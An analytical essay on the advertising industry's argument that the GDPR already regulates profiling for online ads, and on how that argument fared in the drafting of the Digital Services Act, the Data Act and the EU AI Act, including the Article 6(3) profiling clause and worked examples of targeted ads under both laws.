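# The advertising industry's case that the GDPR already governs profiling, and the EU AI Act

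## Profiling under the GDPR and the industry's case before the AI Act, 2016 to 2021

IAB Europe, the European trade association for digital advertising, argues that the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and in application since May 2018, already governs the profiling and automated decisions behind online advertisements. In its view, further rules on the same conduct would duplicate that law and make it less certain. Versions of the argument have accompanied two later EU laws: the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates advertising on online platforms, among other things, and the AI Act of 2024. The strength of the argument depends on what the GDPR requires of those who profile people to show them advertisements, which is a great deal in some respects but surprisingly little in others.

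"IAB" stands for Interactive Advertising Bureau. LobbyFacts' *Interactive Advertising Bureau Europe (IAB Europe)*, an entry in a database of EU lobbying, dates the association to 1998. In comments on the planned DSA, IAB Europe (2020) counted as members 25 national associations, which together had over 5,000 companies, and more than 90 individual companies. By January 2026 its website put the total at over 5,500 organisations. They include advertisers and their agencies, the news sites and other publishers that sell them space, and the technology firms that operate between the two. IAB UK, the British national association, and FEDMA, the Federation of European Direct and Interactive Marketing, also appear below, but they speak for themselves and not for IAB Europe.

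### How an advertisement finds a person

When someone opens a news site, the site and its technology partners can read an advertising identifier from the browser or phone, along with an IP address, the page address and perhaps a rough location. Over time they also record which other pages the person visits and what the person does there. Software infers interests from this record and assigns the person to segments, or "audiences", of people who seem to share them. IAB UK's 2017 answers to the *Feedback request* (2017) from the ICO, the British data protection authority, describe someone who reads about cars, is put in a "new car" segment and is removed when the interest seems to have passed. Much advertising space is then sold by automated auction while the page loads. A car maker's software bids to reach people in the segment, and if it wins, the advertiser's server sends the ad.

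The GDPR covers profiling for advertising even when advertisers have no interest in who the individual is, because an online identifier is enough to make a person identifiable. IAB Europe stresses this lack of interest, and may well be right about it, but it accepts that the GDPR applies and describes most or all of the data involved as personal data.

### What the GDPR requires of all profiling

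Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as interests, preferences, behaviour and location. The new-car segment easily fits this definition. The definition is broad, but a shop that sorts its customers by age and sex for a statistical overview is not profiling them, because it draws no conclusion about any one customer. That example comes from *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), issued by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection authorities. The Working Party revised the guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them that May. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they show how the authorities interpret the GDPR.

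IAB UK called the definition "unhelpfully broad". It wanted regulators to distinguish interest segments, which are large and short-lived, from "enduring profiles" of the kind used to judge a person's creditworthiness. Article 4(4) does not make that distinction or require a profile to last, and the Article 29 Working Party treats categorising people by their interests as a clear case of profiling.

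When profiling people, the controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) must follow the principles in Article 5. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. Controllers may collect data only for specified purposes, and no more than those purposes need. They must keep the data accurate and secure, keep it no longer than necessary, and be able to prove that they comply with the principles. In an example from the guidelines, an app collects location data to show its users nearby restaurants with discounts, then uses the data to work out that one of them gets home late, and advertises pizza delivery to that person. This second use may be incompatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, in which case it may need consent.

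Article 6 adds that every act of processing needs one of six legal bases. For advertising, three are worth discussing:

- **Consent** must be informed, and the guidelines point out how hard that is when a profile consists of inferences the person never supplied.
- **Necessity for a contract** looks like a dead end. An online shop needs a card number and an address to deliver the goods, but it does not need a picture of the customer's tastes, even if the small print mentions one.
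- **Legitimate interests** allow processing without consent, provided that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh the controller's.

The industry cares most about the legal basis of legitimate interests. The Working Party thought that controllers would find it difficult to justify using this basis for intrusive tracking, such as following people across several websites, devices or locations. Article 9 sets stricter rules for data that reveal health, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, including facts that a controller infers, such as a person's state of health guessed from their food shopping.

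Articles 13 and 14 also oblige the controller to tell people who it is, why and on what legal basis it processes their data, who receives it and how long the controller will keep the data. Article 15 lets people request their data, which the Working Party interprets as including their profile and the segments in which the controller has placed them.

The strongest right against advertising profiling is in Article 21. Ordinarily, a person who objects to processing based on legitimate interests must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the controller can still prevail by showing compelling reasons. Article 21(2) and (3) remove both conditions for direct marketing. Once the person objects, the controller must stop using their data for that purpose, including for any related profiling.

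Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk. One listed case is a systematic and extensive evaluation of people that is used to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The ICO gave behavioural advertising as an example in 2017. IAB UK replied that companies should be allowed to assume that interest-based advertising has no such effects. Most of the argument over Article 22 also depends on what "similarly significant" means.

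### Article 22, element by element

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Article 29 Working Party read this as a prohibition that binds controllers whether or not anyone invokes it, and the EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. The article applies only when three conditions are met.

There must be a *decision* about a person. An unused profile in a database is not yet a decision, although every rule in the previous section already applies to it.

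The rule covers only decisions based *solely on automated processing*. A controller cannot avoid it by having an employee approve results without really reviewing them. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data.

The decision must also have a *legal or similarly significant effect*. Cancelling a contract, denying a housing benefit or refusing entry to a country are legal effects. Recital 71 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, and create no duties themselves) gives automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of the "similarly significant" kind. The word "similarly" was not in the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, and the Working Party concluded from its addition that the effect must be comparable to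 a legal one. A decision can qualify if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact or, at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

Even then, the controller may make the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Legitimate interests are not on this list. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data also require explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. The controller must also give people meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Outside Article 22,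 the guidelines describe giving this information only as good practice.

Most profiling falls outside Article 22. The guidelines illustrate the boundary with a loan application. Article 22 applies if an algorithm decides the application and sends out the answer by itself, but not if a bank employee decides after properly considering a computer-generated profile. Both cases involve profiling, so in both the bank needs a legal basis, must inform the applicant and must respect the principles of Article 5. The GDPR therefore regulates profiling in general, including where Article 22 does not apply.

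### Where advertising falls

When the GDPR was new, it was not obvious that advertising would fall outside Article 22. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) thought Article 22 could prohibit a wide range of algorithms then in use, including computational advertising. However, they discussed decisions that "significantly affect" people without addressing the significance of the word "similarly", on which the regulators later relied.

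In 2017, IAB UK argued instead for a narrow reading, confined to individual profiles used for decisions such as credit or jobs, and maintained that interest-based advertising could never have a legal effect. It also objected to the ICO's initial view that significant effects included distress and loss of "peace of mind". It argued that such effects vary from person to person and from day to day, so a company could not know in advance whether the article applied to it. This is a fair point about legal certainty, and the final guidelines contain neither criterion.

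They do not contain the blanket exemption either. In "many typical cases", the Article 29 Working Party wrote, targeted advertising will not have a similarly significant effect. Its example is an ad for a mainstream online fashion shop, aimed at women in the Brussels region aged 25 to 35 who are probably interested in clothes. But it may have such an effect, depending on

- how intrusive the profiling is, including whether it tracks people across websites, devices and services;
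- what the people concerned expect and want;
- how the ad reaches them;
- whether the advertiser uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities.

The guidelines then describe someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees ads for high-interest loans, signs up and falls further into debt. Personalised prices high enough to stop someone from buying a product could also qualify. Under the guidelines, organisations should in general refrain from profiling children for marketing.

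The Working Party states in this passage that online advertising involves solely automated decision-making, which leaves the effect on the person as the only open issue. Its reassuring example, the fashion ad, rests on a "simple demographic profile". But the first factor on the list, tracking across websites, is close to IAB UK's own description of interest-based advertising as inferring interests from browsing "over multiple sites". One factor need not be decisive, but the fashion ad is a weaker precedent for the industry's main product than it looks.

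### The industry papers of 2020

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on artificial intelligence and asked whether AI needed new legislation. FEDMA replied that the GDPR "ensures adequate protection to personal data in the context of AI", and that its principles were flexible enough for unforeseen technologies. It argued that the EU should first implement and assess its existing laws. It also argued that any new obligations should cover only high-risk applications, and that machine learning for marketing involved no high risks. In support, it cited the 2018 guidelines for the view that most advertising has no legal or similarly significant effect.

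The paper is less categorical than that summary. FEDMA reproduced the regulators' four factors in a footnote and conceded that advertising tools that rely on sensitive data "may be high risk", though pseudonymisation (keeping names apart from the rest of the data) could reduce some of the danger. That concession is hard to reconcile with "no high risks". FEDMA also suggested defining high-risk AI as a use that carries possible risks and has "a legal or similar impact" on a large audience. This definition comes very close to extending Article 22's threshold to AI law. If the EU had adopted it, an advertiser whose ads fell below the Article 22 threshold could readily have argued that they fell below the AI threshold too.

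On 8 September 2020, IAB Europe submitted comments on the planned DSA, which concerned advertising rules in general, not AI. It wrote that the GDPR "unambiguously" establishes the principles of data protection in digital advertising. It listed users' rights, including access, erasure, objection, compensation and the protection of Article 22, and asked that any new framework acknowledge these rights, "not duplicate them", and avoid creating legal uncertainty through ambiguous related provisions. It also pointed to its Transparency & Consent Framework, a technical standard that websites use to record users' choices about their data and pass them to advertising companies.

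IAB Europe's description of what the GDPR covers is largely right. The rights apply to advertising data, and a second right of access in another statute would mostly cause confusion. But the objection to duplication applies only where the rules overlap. The GDPR gives people rights over data about themselves. It does not require anyone to label an ad or say who paid for it, so rules on those matters would not duplicate it. IAB Europe also noted that Recital 58 expressly mentions online advertising. This shows that lawmakers had advertising in view, but the recital mentions it as an example of a problem, because the number of actors and the complexity of the technology make it difficult for people to know who is collecting their data and why.

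Six weeks later, on 19 October, IAB Europe (2020) disputed the EDPB's interpretation of the existing law in a response to its draft guidelines on the targeting of social media users. The association welcomed the attempt at uniform interpretation but objected to the Board's positions on legitimate interests and on when companies share responsibility as joint controllers. It argued that the choice of legal basis should depend on the specific situation, and that the Board should not rule out legitimate interests for whole classes of targeting. This dispute doesn't show that the GDPR fails to cover advertising, but it fits poorly with the word "unambiguously", because an advertiser who does not know whether it needs consent already lacks certainty under the GDPR.

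IAB Europe also disputed the Board's reading of Article 22. The Board had suggested that profiling for targeted ads could trigger the article, and gave online betting as an example. IAB Europe called this unhelpful. It said that betting was already heavily regulated in the member states, and that without targeting a platform could not keep betting ads away from people too young for them. It also argued that the Board was judging which kinds of advertising were appropriate, which was outside the Board's remit.

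The point about age is sound, but it concerns only keeping people out of an audience. The concern in the 2018 guidelines was selecting people *because* of a known weakness, where the product matters only in combination with the person who sees it. IAB Europe's reply does not address that case. It also weakens the September argument that existing protections make new rules unnecessary. The more rarely targeting triggers Article 22, the less that article supports the argument, which must then rest more on the GDPR's general duties and the right to object.

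## The negotiations over high-risk profiling, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, fourteen months after the White Paper that FEDMA had replied to. The proposal reserved its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. The provider, meaning whoever develops or markets such a system, would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it.

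A system could become high-risk in two ways. It could be part of a product that already needed outside safety checks under EU law, or it could serve a purpose listed in Annex III. The list covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and democratic processes. Under the Commission's original text, which the European Parliament (2023) later printed beside its own amendments, any system with a listed purpose was high-risk, however little it influenced the outcome.

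Advertising was not one of the eight areas. Software that selects ads would easily have counted as AI, because the Commission's definition included statistical and optimisation methods as well as machine learning. But counting as AI brought few duties by itself. The annex mentioned advertising only under employment, where it covered systems for recruiting people, "notably for advertising vacancies". It mentioned profiling only in connection with the police. Personalised advertising for cars or clothes therefore stayed outside the high-risk class, however much profiling it involved.

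The Commission added in a recital that classifying a system as high-risk did not make it lawful under data protection law, and that the Act did not provide a legal basis for using personal data. A recruiter using such a system would have to comply with both laws, so the Commission had intended some overlap between them from the start.

The public could comment until 6 August 2021, and the legal news site JD Supra counted 304 submissions. In September, DOT Europe (2021), which represents large internet companies, supported the risk-based approach but wanted to limit the high-risk class to "dangerous and harmful applications". In November, 123 civil society organisations instead made nine recommendations for putting people's fundamental rights first, according to a later account by AlgorithmWatch and its partners.

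### What Parliament sought to add

Parliament's committees tabled their amendments in 2022. In an opinion for the European Parliament (2022), the culture committee's rapporteur wanted a longer high-risk list in education, media and culture. Profiling came up instead in a June 2022 proposal, included in Parltrack's *97 Amendments of Sophia IN 'T VELD related to 2021/0106(COD)*, to ban police systems that use it to predict whether someone will offend.

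Although neither proposal was about selling things, the Advertising Information Group, a European trade association, was worried by July. Its *AIG Newsletter 25 July 2022* (2022) told members that the AI Act amendments and a separate proposal on political advertising both "look to restrict the use of personal data for online advertising". The newsletter did not specify which amendments, so it is better evidence of the industry's concern than of what members of Parliament had proposed.

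Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Curreli's *AI Act enters the final phase of adoption process*. Three of Parliament's changes to Annex III affected advertising or nearly did.

The entry on recruitment now referred to "placing targeted job advertisements" instead of advertising vacancies in general. The narrower wording makes more sense because a person whom the software never selects for a targeted ad may not learn that the job exists, a risk that doesn't arise when everyone can see the vacancy.

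Parliament also added systems meant to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. It exempted tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A system that chose which voters saw which political ad would probably have been high-risk.

The third addition was the recommender systems that decide which posts appear in a person's feed on the largest social media platforms. The European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes these platforms as those with more than 45 million users. The amendment covered recommendations of "user-generated content", which does not normally include commercial ads. Under this wording, the software that ranked a friend's holiday photos would have been high-risk, but the software that chose the hotel ad beneath them probably would not have been, even though both can rely on much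 the same profile of the user.

Parliament made the list less strict in one respect. A system in Annex III would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of the argument in the autumn was about this condition.

### IAB Europe's argument in its own papers

IAB Europe appears to have published no submission on the AI Act proposal. Its online list of policy positions includes none, and its first policy paper on AI seems to be the one that Wakefield (2025) presented in *Artificial Intelligence and Europe's Digital Advertising Frontier*. During these years, IAB Europe made its argument in papers on two related laws.

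On 31 January 2022 IAB Europe (2022) commented on the planned regulation on political advertising. It feared that a loose definition of "political" would catch ordinary commercial campaigns. It argued that commercial data-driven advertising was "already well regulated", mainly by data protection law but also by consumer law, and that including it would create "an unnecessary legal overlap" and a possible compliance burden. The association asked for targeting rules that aligned with the GDPR and would not hinder data protection authorities in interpreting and applying the law. It supported more transparency for users, though it wondered what a publisher's "reasonable efforts" to give complete information would amount to.

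IAB Europe argued more boldly in its Data Act paper of 20 October 2022. The Data Act was meant to let users of connected products, such as cars, smartwatches and electricity meters, share the resulting data with other companies. Article 6.2(b) of the draft barred those companies from using the data for profiling unless this was necessary to provide the service the user had requested. IAB Europe (2022) wrote that the restriction was "in conflict with the GDPR", citing its Articles 5 and 22, and that profiling was "a lawful and legitimate practice" subject to the GDPR's requirements.

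"Conflict" is too strong a word. Two laws conflict when obeying one means breaking the other, and a company could have obeyed both by not profiling. Neither Article 5 nor Article 22 gives anyone a right to profile. IAB Europe could fairly say that the EU had decided in 2016 to allow profiling under conditions, and that the Data Act would reverse that decision for one class of data. This is a policy argument, which lawmakers are free to reject.

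In the association's redraft, Article 6.2(b) would forbid only profiling "in breach with the provisions of the GDPR including articles 21 and 22", and the exception for requested services would remain. The GDPR already prohibits such profiling, so the new article would have added almost nothing. Read literally, it would even have allowed a breach where the service required one, which IAB Europe surely did not intend.

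A better argument in the same paper has little to do with the GDPR. Oddly for a law meant to open up markets, the draft let the "data holder", typically the manufacturer, profile its customers but prohibited profiling by the company with which a customer chose to share the data.

In April 2023 IAB Europe repeated these points in a joint letter with the Advertising Information Group, FEDMA and other trade associations, which it published as *Data Act vs GDPR* (2023). The signatories objected that the Data Act would take the GDPR's legal bases for profiling away from companies that had adapted to that law. They also complained that authorities and courts were still working out what the "very broad definition" of profiling covered, so a ban would reach further than lawmakers realised. Their example was an app that tells people their monthly electricity use. It is not a good example, because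 a user who asks for that figure has requested the service, so the exception would seem to apply.

These papers are only partly relevant to the AI Act. The disputed article of the Data Act would have prohibited most profiling with the shared data, whereas under the AI Act a provider may still sell a high-risk system if it tests, documents and supervises it. The complaint about lost legal bases therefore has no real counterpart in the AI Act negotiations, but the complaints about overlap and uncertainty do.

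### The profiling clause of October 2023

After the June vote, Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, began trilogues, the closed negotiations in which they settle a law's final text. FEDMA's *AI Act* compares the three texts and adds the federation's comments. Parliament and the Council both wanted to soften the automatic rule in Article 6. The Council would have exempted an Annex III system if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to cause significant risk. Parliament would have applied the rule only to systems that posed a significant risk. A provider who thought its system did not would have had to notify an authority, which would have had three months to object, and providers who misclassified their systems would have faced fines.

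Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 November 2023* (2023) reported the compromise that Parliament's rapporteur, Brando Benifei, had described to two committees. An Annex III system would not be classed as high-risk if, for example, it performed a narrow procedural task or only improved the quality of something a person had produced. This exemption, which became Article 6(3), came with the proviso that "AI systems performing profiling will always be considered high risk."

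Such a profiling clause prevents providers from treating the evaluation of people as a small preparatory step. A provider might describe software that scores job applicants for reliability in that way, even though it evaluates them as people. Software that only converts their applications into a common format, by contrast, performs a narrow procedural task without judging anyone.

On 23 October, DOT Europe (2023) argued in an open letter to the negotiators that "automatically classifying all systems which carry out profiling as high-risk" would undermine the flexibility to fit the rules to the risk of each use. It warned of an "overly broad and disproportionate new high-risk area in Annex III" and said that treating profiling as generally harmful to fundamental rights would be inconsistent with the GDPR.

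DOT Europe was probably wrong that the clause covered "all systems". That reading would have transformed the law for advertisers, because nearly every system that personalises ads carries out profiling. But the clause was an exception to an exemption that applied only to systems in Annex III. A system outside the annex was not high-risk to begin with, so the clause would not have affected it. DOT Europe came close to conceding this when it called the wording a "loophole to the exemption". The adopted clause is explicitly limited to Annex III systems, and the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat the "exception for profiling" as part of the Article 6(3) filter.

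The exact wording of the October draft is uncertain because DOT Europe did not quote the clause. If the clause did not mention Annex III, as the newsletter's account suggests, a court could have read it as a free-standing rule, so it was reasonable to ask the negotiators to clarify it. But the letter also proposed that profiling should count as high-risk only where it had "significant legal effects on the individual". DOT Europe presented this test as consistent with the GDPR, but it was narrower than the GDPR's own test because it left out the "similarly significant" effects in Article 22.

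FEDMA's comments predate the profiling clause and do not mention it. FEDMA asked lawmakers to keep data-driven marketing out of the high-risk class, and observed that job advertising was the only kind of advertising that all three institutions had listed. It also wanted assurance that the Act's ban on subliminal and manipulative techniques would not catch legitimate marketing, and cited a recital in which Parliament had said that lawful advertising should not in itself violate the ban. The contents of Annex III mattered much more to a retailer or a car maker than the profiling clause did, because the clause could affect only companies whose uses were already listed, such as those placing targeted job ads.

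The negotiators kept the clause. They reached political agreement on 9 December 2023, according to Radel-Cormann's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (2024).

### The industry's arguments and the replies

Trade associations tended to run several arguments together in these papers. They are easier to judge separately, since some are much better than others.

The argument closest to IAB Europe's is that the GDPR already applies to anyone who profiles people. Parliament agreed with that much, and one of its recitals lists the GDPR among the binding rules that "already apply or are relevant to AI systems today".

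However, the GDPR does not address everything that can go wrong with the systems it applies to. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum explains in *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* that the proposed Act covered software producing predictions and recommendations, which courts and data protection authorities had generally not treated as fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts such decisions, therefore rarely applies to this software. The two laws also place their main duties on different companies. When an employer buys a tool for ranking applicants, the employer is normally the controller under the GDPR, but only the developer can repair a model that learned from skewed data, and the AI Act puts that duty on the developer.

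The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of data, had issued a joint opinion on the proposal in June 2021, and Parliament added a reference to that opinion in the preamble. Parliament also wanted providers to state in their declaration of conformity that any system processing personal data complied with the GDPR. Parliament was therefore treating the GDPR as a condition of the new regime, while the industry cited it as a reason not to create one.

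CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet companies, made the most careful argument about legal certainty in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023). It argued that a company must be able to tell in advance whether its system is high-risk, which requires narrow, well-defined entries in Annex III, a definition of "significant risk" and official guidelines with concrete cases. Parliament's definition combined the severity, intensity, probability and duration of an effect with its reach, and two honest lawyers could easily weigh those factors differently.

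The consumer organisation BEUC shared this concern but drew the opposite conclusion. In a letter of 2 October, *AI Act* (2023), it urged the negotiators to return to the Commission's automatic rule. A filter would let developers decide whether their own systems were high-risk, and BEUC expected this to cause "high legal uncertainty", different practices across the single market and an advantage for the least scrupulous companies. More than 100 civil society organisations had earlier joined BEUC in an open letter against the filter.

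On certainty alone, BEUC had the better case, because it is easier to tell whether a system is on a list than whether its risk is significant. CCIA Europe wanted both certainty and case-by-case assessment, but more of one usually means less of the other. The profiling clause replaces a judgement about risk with a yes-or-no question, although the answer is only as clear as the definition of profiling, which IAB Europe and its co-signatories had complained about that spring.

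The complaint of **double regulation** is that two laws impose separate duties on the same conduct for the same purpose. For transport and tourism, an amendment by Ondřej Kovařík, a member of the European Parliament, would have applied the AI Act only where no sector law with equal or stricter rules was in place (Parltrack, *148 Amendments of Ondřej KOVAŘÍK related to 2021/0106(COD)*). That is a fair test of duplication because it depends on whether the older law already does what the AI Act would do.

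CCIA Europe's best example was recommender systems. The DSA already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including recommender systems, and only the Commission enforced those obligations. A second law with different enforcers could produce contradictory orders. The DSA was also too new for anyone to know how well it worked. Similarly, the planned regulation on political advertising would cover much of what Parliament wanted to include in the AI Act about influencing voters.

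Parliament had anticipated part of this. In its recital, it gave enforcement of the new provision to the DSA's authorities and said that compliance with the AI Act should help platforms meet their DSA obligations. The duties also differ somewhat, since the DSA covers what a service does to its users and to society, and the AI Act covers how a provider builds and documents a system. This was still the industry's strongest case of overlap, but it rested on the DSA rather than the GDPR. DOT Europe relied on the same two advertising and platform laws when it warned about overlap, so the best evidence of double regulation in these negotiations gives little support to the claim that data protection law already suffices.

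The proportionality argument was that the burden should match the danger, even where no other law overlaps. CCIA Europe gave the example of a call centre that uses AI to route calls to staff who speak the caller's language. Parliament's entry on allocating work according to personal traits could have made that system high-risk, which does seem excessive. CCIA Europe also argued that recommender systems "merely" personalise what people see, and that a provider's size has no bearing on risk.

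The point about size is less convincing. Parliament was worried about public opinion and elections, where the number of people a system reaches is a large part of the risk, whereas a flaw in a medical device is equally dangerous whoever makes it. The industry's argument is sound for ordinary commercial advertising, and the Commission, Parliament and the Council did not dispute it in their texts. All three left ads for cars or dresses off the high-risk list but included targeted job ads, where an advertiser who relies on the wrong profile can deprive someone of the chance to apply.

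## How the adopted AI Act treats the GDPR, profiling and advertising

Parliament approved the negotiated text on 13 March 2024, the Council of the EU followed in May, and the AI Act entered into force that August as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Nothing in the adopted text contradicts the trade associations' argument that the GDPR already governs profiling. The Act leaves the GDPR in place and adds its own duties, most of which apply to a short list of uses.

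### The GDPR continues to apply

Under Article 2(7), the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. Narrow exceptions let developers use certain personal data to correct bias, and to test systems of public interest under an authority's supervision. Recital 10 adds that people keep all their rights under data protection law, including those concerning solely automated decisions and profiling. An employer whose software rejects applicants by itself must therefore comply with Article 22 GDPR, even if the software meets the AI Act's requirements.

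Under Recital 63, as in the Commission's proposal, classifying an AI system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other legislation. The Act also provides no legal basis for processing personal data unless one of its provisions specifically does so.

Recitals do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, according to the explanatory page *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the articles. This hardly matters for recital 10, because Article 2(7) has much the same content in binding form, but it matters more for recital 29, which concerns advertising and is discussed below.

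Lawmakers therefore accepted the industry's premise that the GDPR already governs profiling, but not the conclusion it drew. The Commission explains on its overview page, *AI Act*, that existing legislation provides "some protection" but is "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". Its example is a job applicant who cannot find out whether an AI system has treated them unfairly, because nobody can explain how the system reached its result.

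### From Annex III to the profiling clause

Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends first on its intended purpose, as the provider defines it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the list of purposes as exhaustive and says that only a formal amendment by the Commission can change it. Even a system in one of the eight broad areas, such as employment, is not high-risk under the annex unless its particular use is listed. Having a person check the output does not change the classification, since the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

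A provider whose system is on the list can then turn to the exemption in Article 6(3), which applies if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade each child would enter.
- It improves the result of work that a person has finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a written decision.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. Software that notices a teacher's inconsistent marking is an example.
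- It prepares for an assessment, perhaps by finding the relevant legal provisions for an official who will decide a benefits claim.

The Commission reads the Act as exempting a system that meets any one of the conditions, without a separate assessment of its risk. This partly answers CCIA Europe's complaint that companies could not predict what "significant risk" meant, because identifying the kind of task a system performs is easier than weighing severity against probability. But the Commission interprets the conditions narrowly. In its view, software that scores or ranks applications does more than a procedural task, and a provider cannot qualify by splitting one system into several parts that look harmless. Providers who use the exemption must document their reasoning before they sell the system, and must also register the system.

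The profiling clause then removes the exemption from any Annex III system that profiles people, as the GDPR defines profiling. In one of the Commission's examples, customs software that rates a shipment's risk from its route and contents does not profile people, because it evaluates goods. In another, a tool that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies might qualify for the exemption, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and stays high-risk.

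Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk, because the clause, like recital 53, applies only to systems in Annex III. Nannini argues in *From Categorical to Contextual* that joining the high-risk rules to the GDPR's definition of profiling produces a binary framework that may not suit the varied ways in which recommender systems influence people. The result is indeed rather crude. A recruitment tool that profiles people lightly is high-risk, while software that profiles millions of people intensively to arrange their social media feeds is not, because negotiators dropped Parliament's proposed entry on recommender systems during the trilogues.

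### Which advertising is on the list

Three entries in Annex III are relevant to advertising. The first covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements".

Annex III also keeps Parliament's entry on influencing elections and voters, including its exception for campaign logistics. If software that decides which voters see a party's ad also profiles them, the profiling clause rules out the Article 6(3) exemption.

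The Act's high-risk list also includes emotion recognition. A screen in a shop window that reads the faces of passers-by and picks an ad to suit their mood would probably be high-risk. Guessing a mood from someone's clicks would not, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as a face or voice.

IAB Europe took a similar view of the classification in a white paper that Wakefield presented in July 2025 and to which Google, Meta, Criteo and WPP Media contributed. The association correctly wrote that most uses of AI in digital advertising are not high-risk. But its conclusion that the sector therefore "lies largely outside" the Act's immediate scope goes a little too far, because the transparency duties in Article 50 and the bans in Article 5 also apply to systems that are not high-risk.

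IAB Europe objected to Article 50 in the same paper, arguing that labels on AI-generated ads could tire viewers and lead them to assume that anything without a label is true. This objection does not concern duplication of the GDPR, which does not require anyone to label synthetic images.

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit people's vulnerabilities, to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. FEDMA had wanted assurance that this would not catch legitimate marketing. Recital 29 provides it by stating that common and legitimate commercial practices, "for example in the field of advertising", are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the applicable law. An advertiser that obtained its data in breach of the GDPR therefore cannot rely on the recital, although the breach would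 not by itself make the ad manipulative.

In February 2025, when the bans took effect, the Commission issued non-binding guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The European Audiovisual Observatory links them to the older EU ban on subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, such as images too brief for a viewer to notice. The guidelines also discuss social scoring, which Article 5 bans when a score based on people's behaviour or character leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission treats profiling as a form of evaluation that this ban can cover. Its example of an unacceptable case is an insurer that uses spending data to decide who can get life insurance. But it considers AI-targeted commercial advertising legitimate, subject to conditions.

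### Three advertisements under both laws

A woman reads marathon training plans, an advertising company's software places her in a segment of runners, and she sees an ad for running shoes. This is profiling under the GDPR, so the company needs a legal basis, must tell her what it does with her data, and must stop profiling her for direct marketing if she objects. Article 22 almost certainly does not apply, because seeing a shoe ad has no legal or similarly significant effect on her.

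The AI Act adds very little to the GDPR for a system that targets ordinary shoe ads. The system is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the ads are not the kind of manipulation it bans. Companies that build or use the software must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that lawmakers softened in 2026.

If the software instead inferred from her searches that she had a heart condition, much stricter rules would apply under the older laws. Article 9 GDPR restricts the use of health data, and the DSA also prohibits online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with such data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) confirm that this prohibition applies even if the platform has a valid legal basis and exception under the GDPR. The industry is right that the AI Act would add nothing useful for this ad, and lawmakers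 did not try to make it add anything.

Suppose a man searches for help with unpaid bills, and software infers that he is in debt and shows him an ad for a very high-interest loan. Debt is not one of the GDPR's sensitive categories, so neither Article 9 nor the DSA's prohibition protects him unless the profile also contains sensitive data, such as his health. The Article 29 Working Party used a similar case to show when an ad might meet the Article 22 threshold. If this ad meets it, the advertiser cannot rely on legitimate interests and in practice would probably need the man's explicit consent.

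The AI Act's list of high-risk systems, in Annex III, includes software that evaluates people's creditworthiness. A tool that only finds people likely to click on loan ads does not obviously do that. A tool that estimates whether people would repay, and shows the offer only to those it expects to, comes much closer. If a tool is on the list, the profiling clause rules out any exemption from high-risk status.

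Article 5 may apply in either case. It prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from a person's "specific social or economic situation", if this materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Proving both will be difficult, and many unpleasant loan ads will probably remain legal. But while a desperate borrower can explicitly consent to an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR, consent does not make an exploitative system lawful under Article 5.

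An employer might, for example, hire an advertising company whose AI system predicts who would suit a vacancy and shows those people the job ad. The system is high-risk because Annex III lists this use, and no exception applies because the system profiles people.

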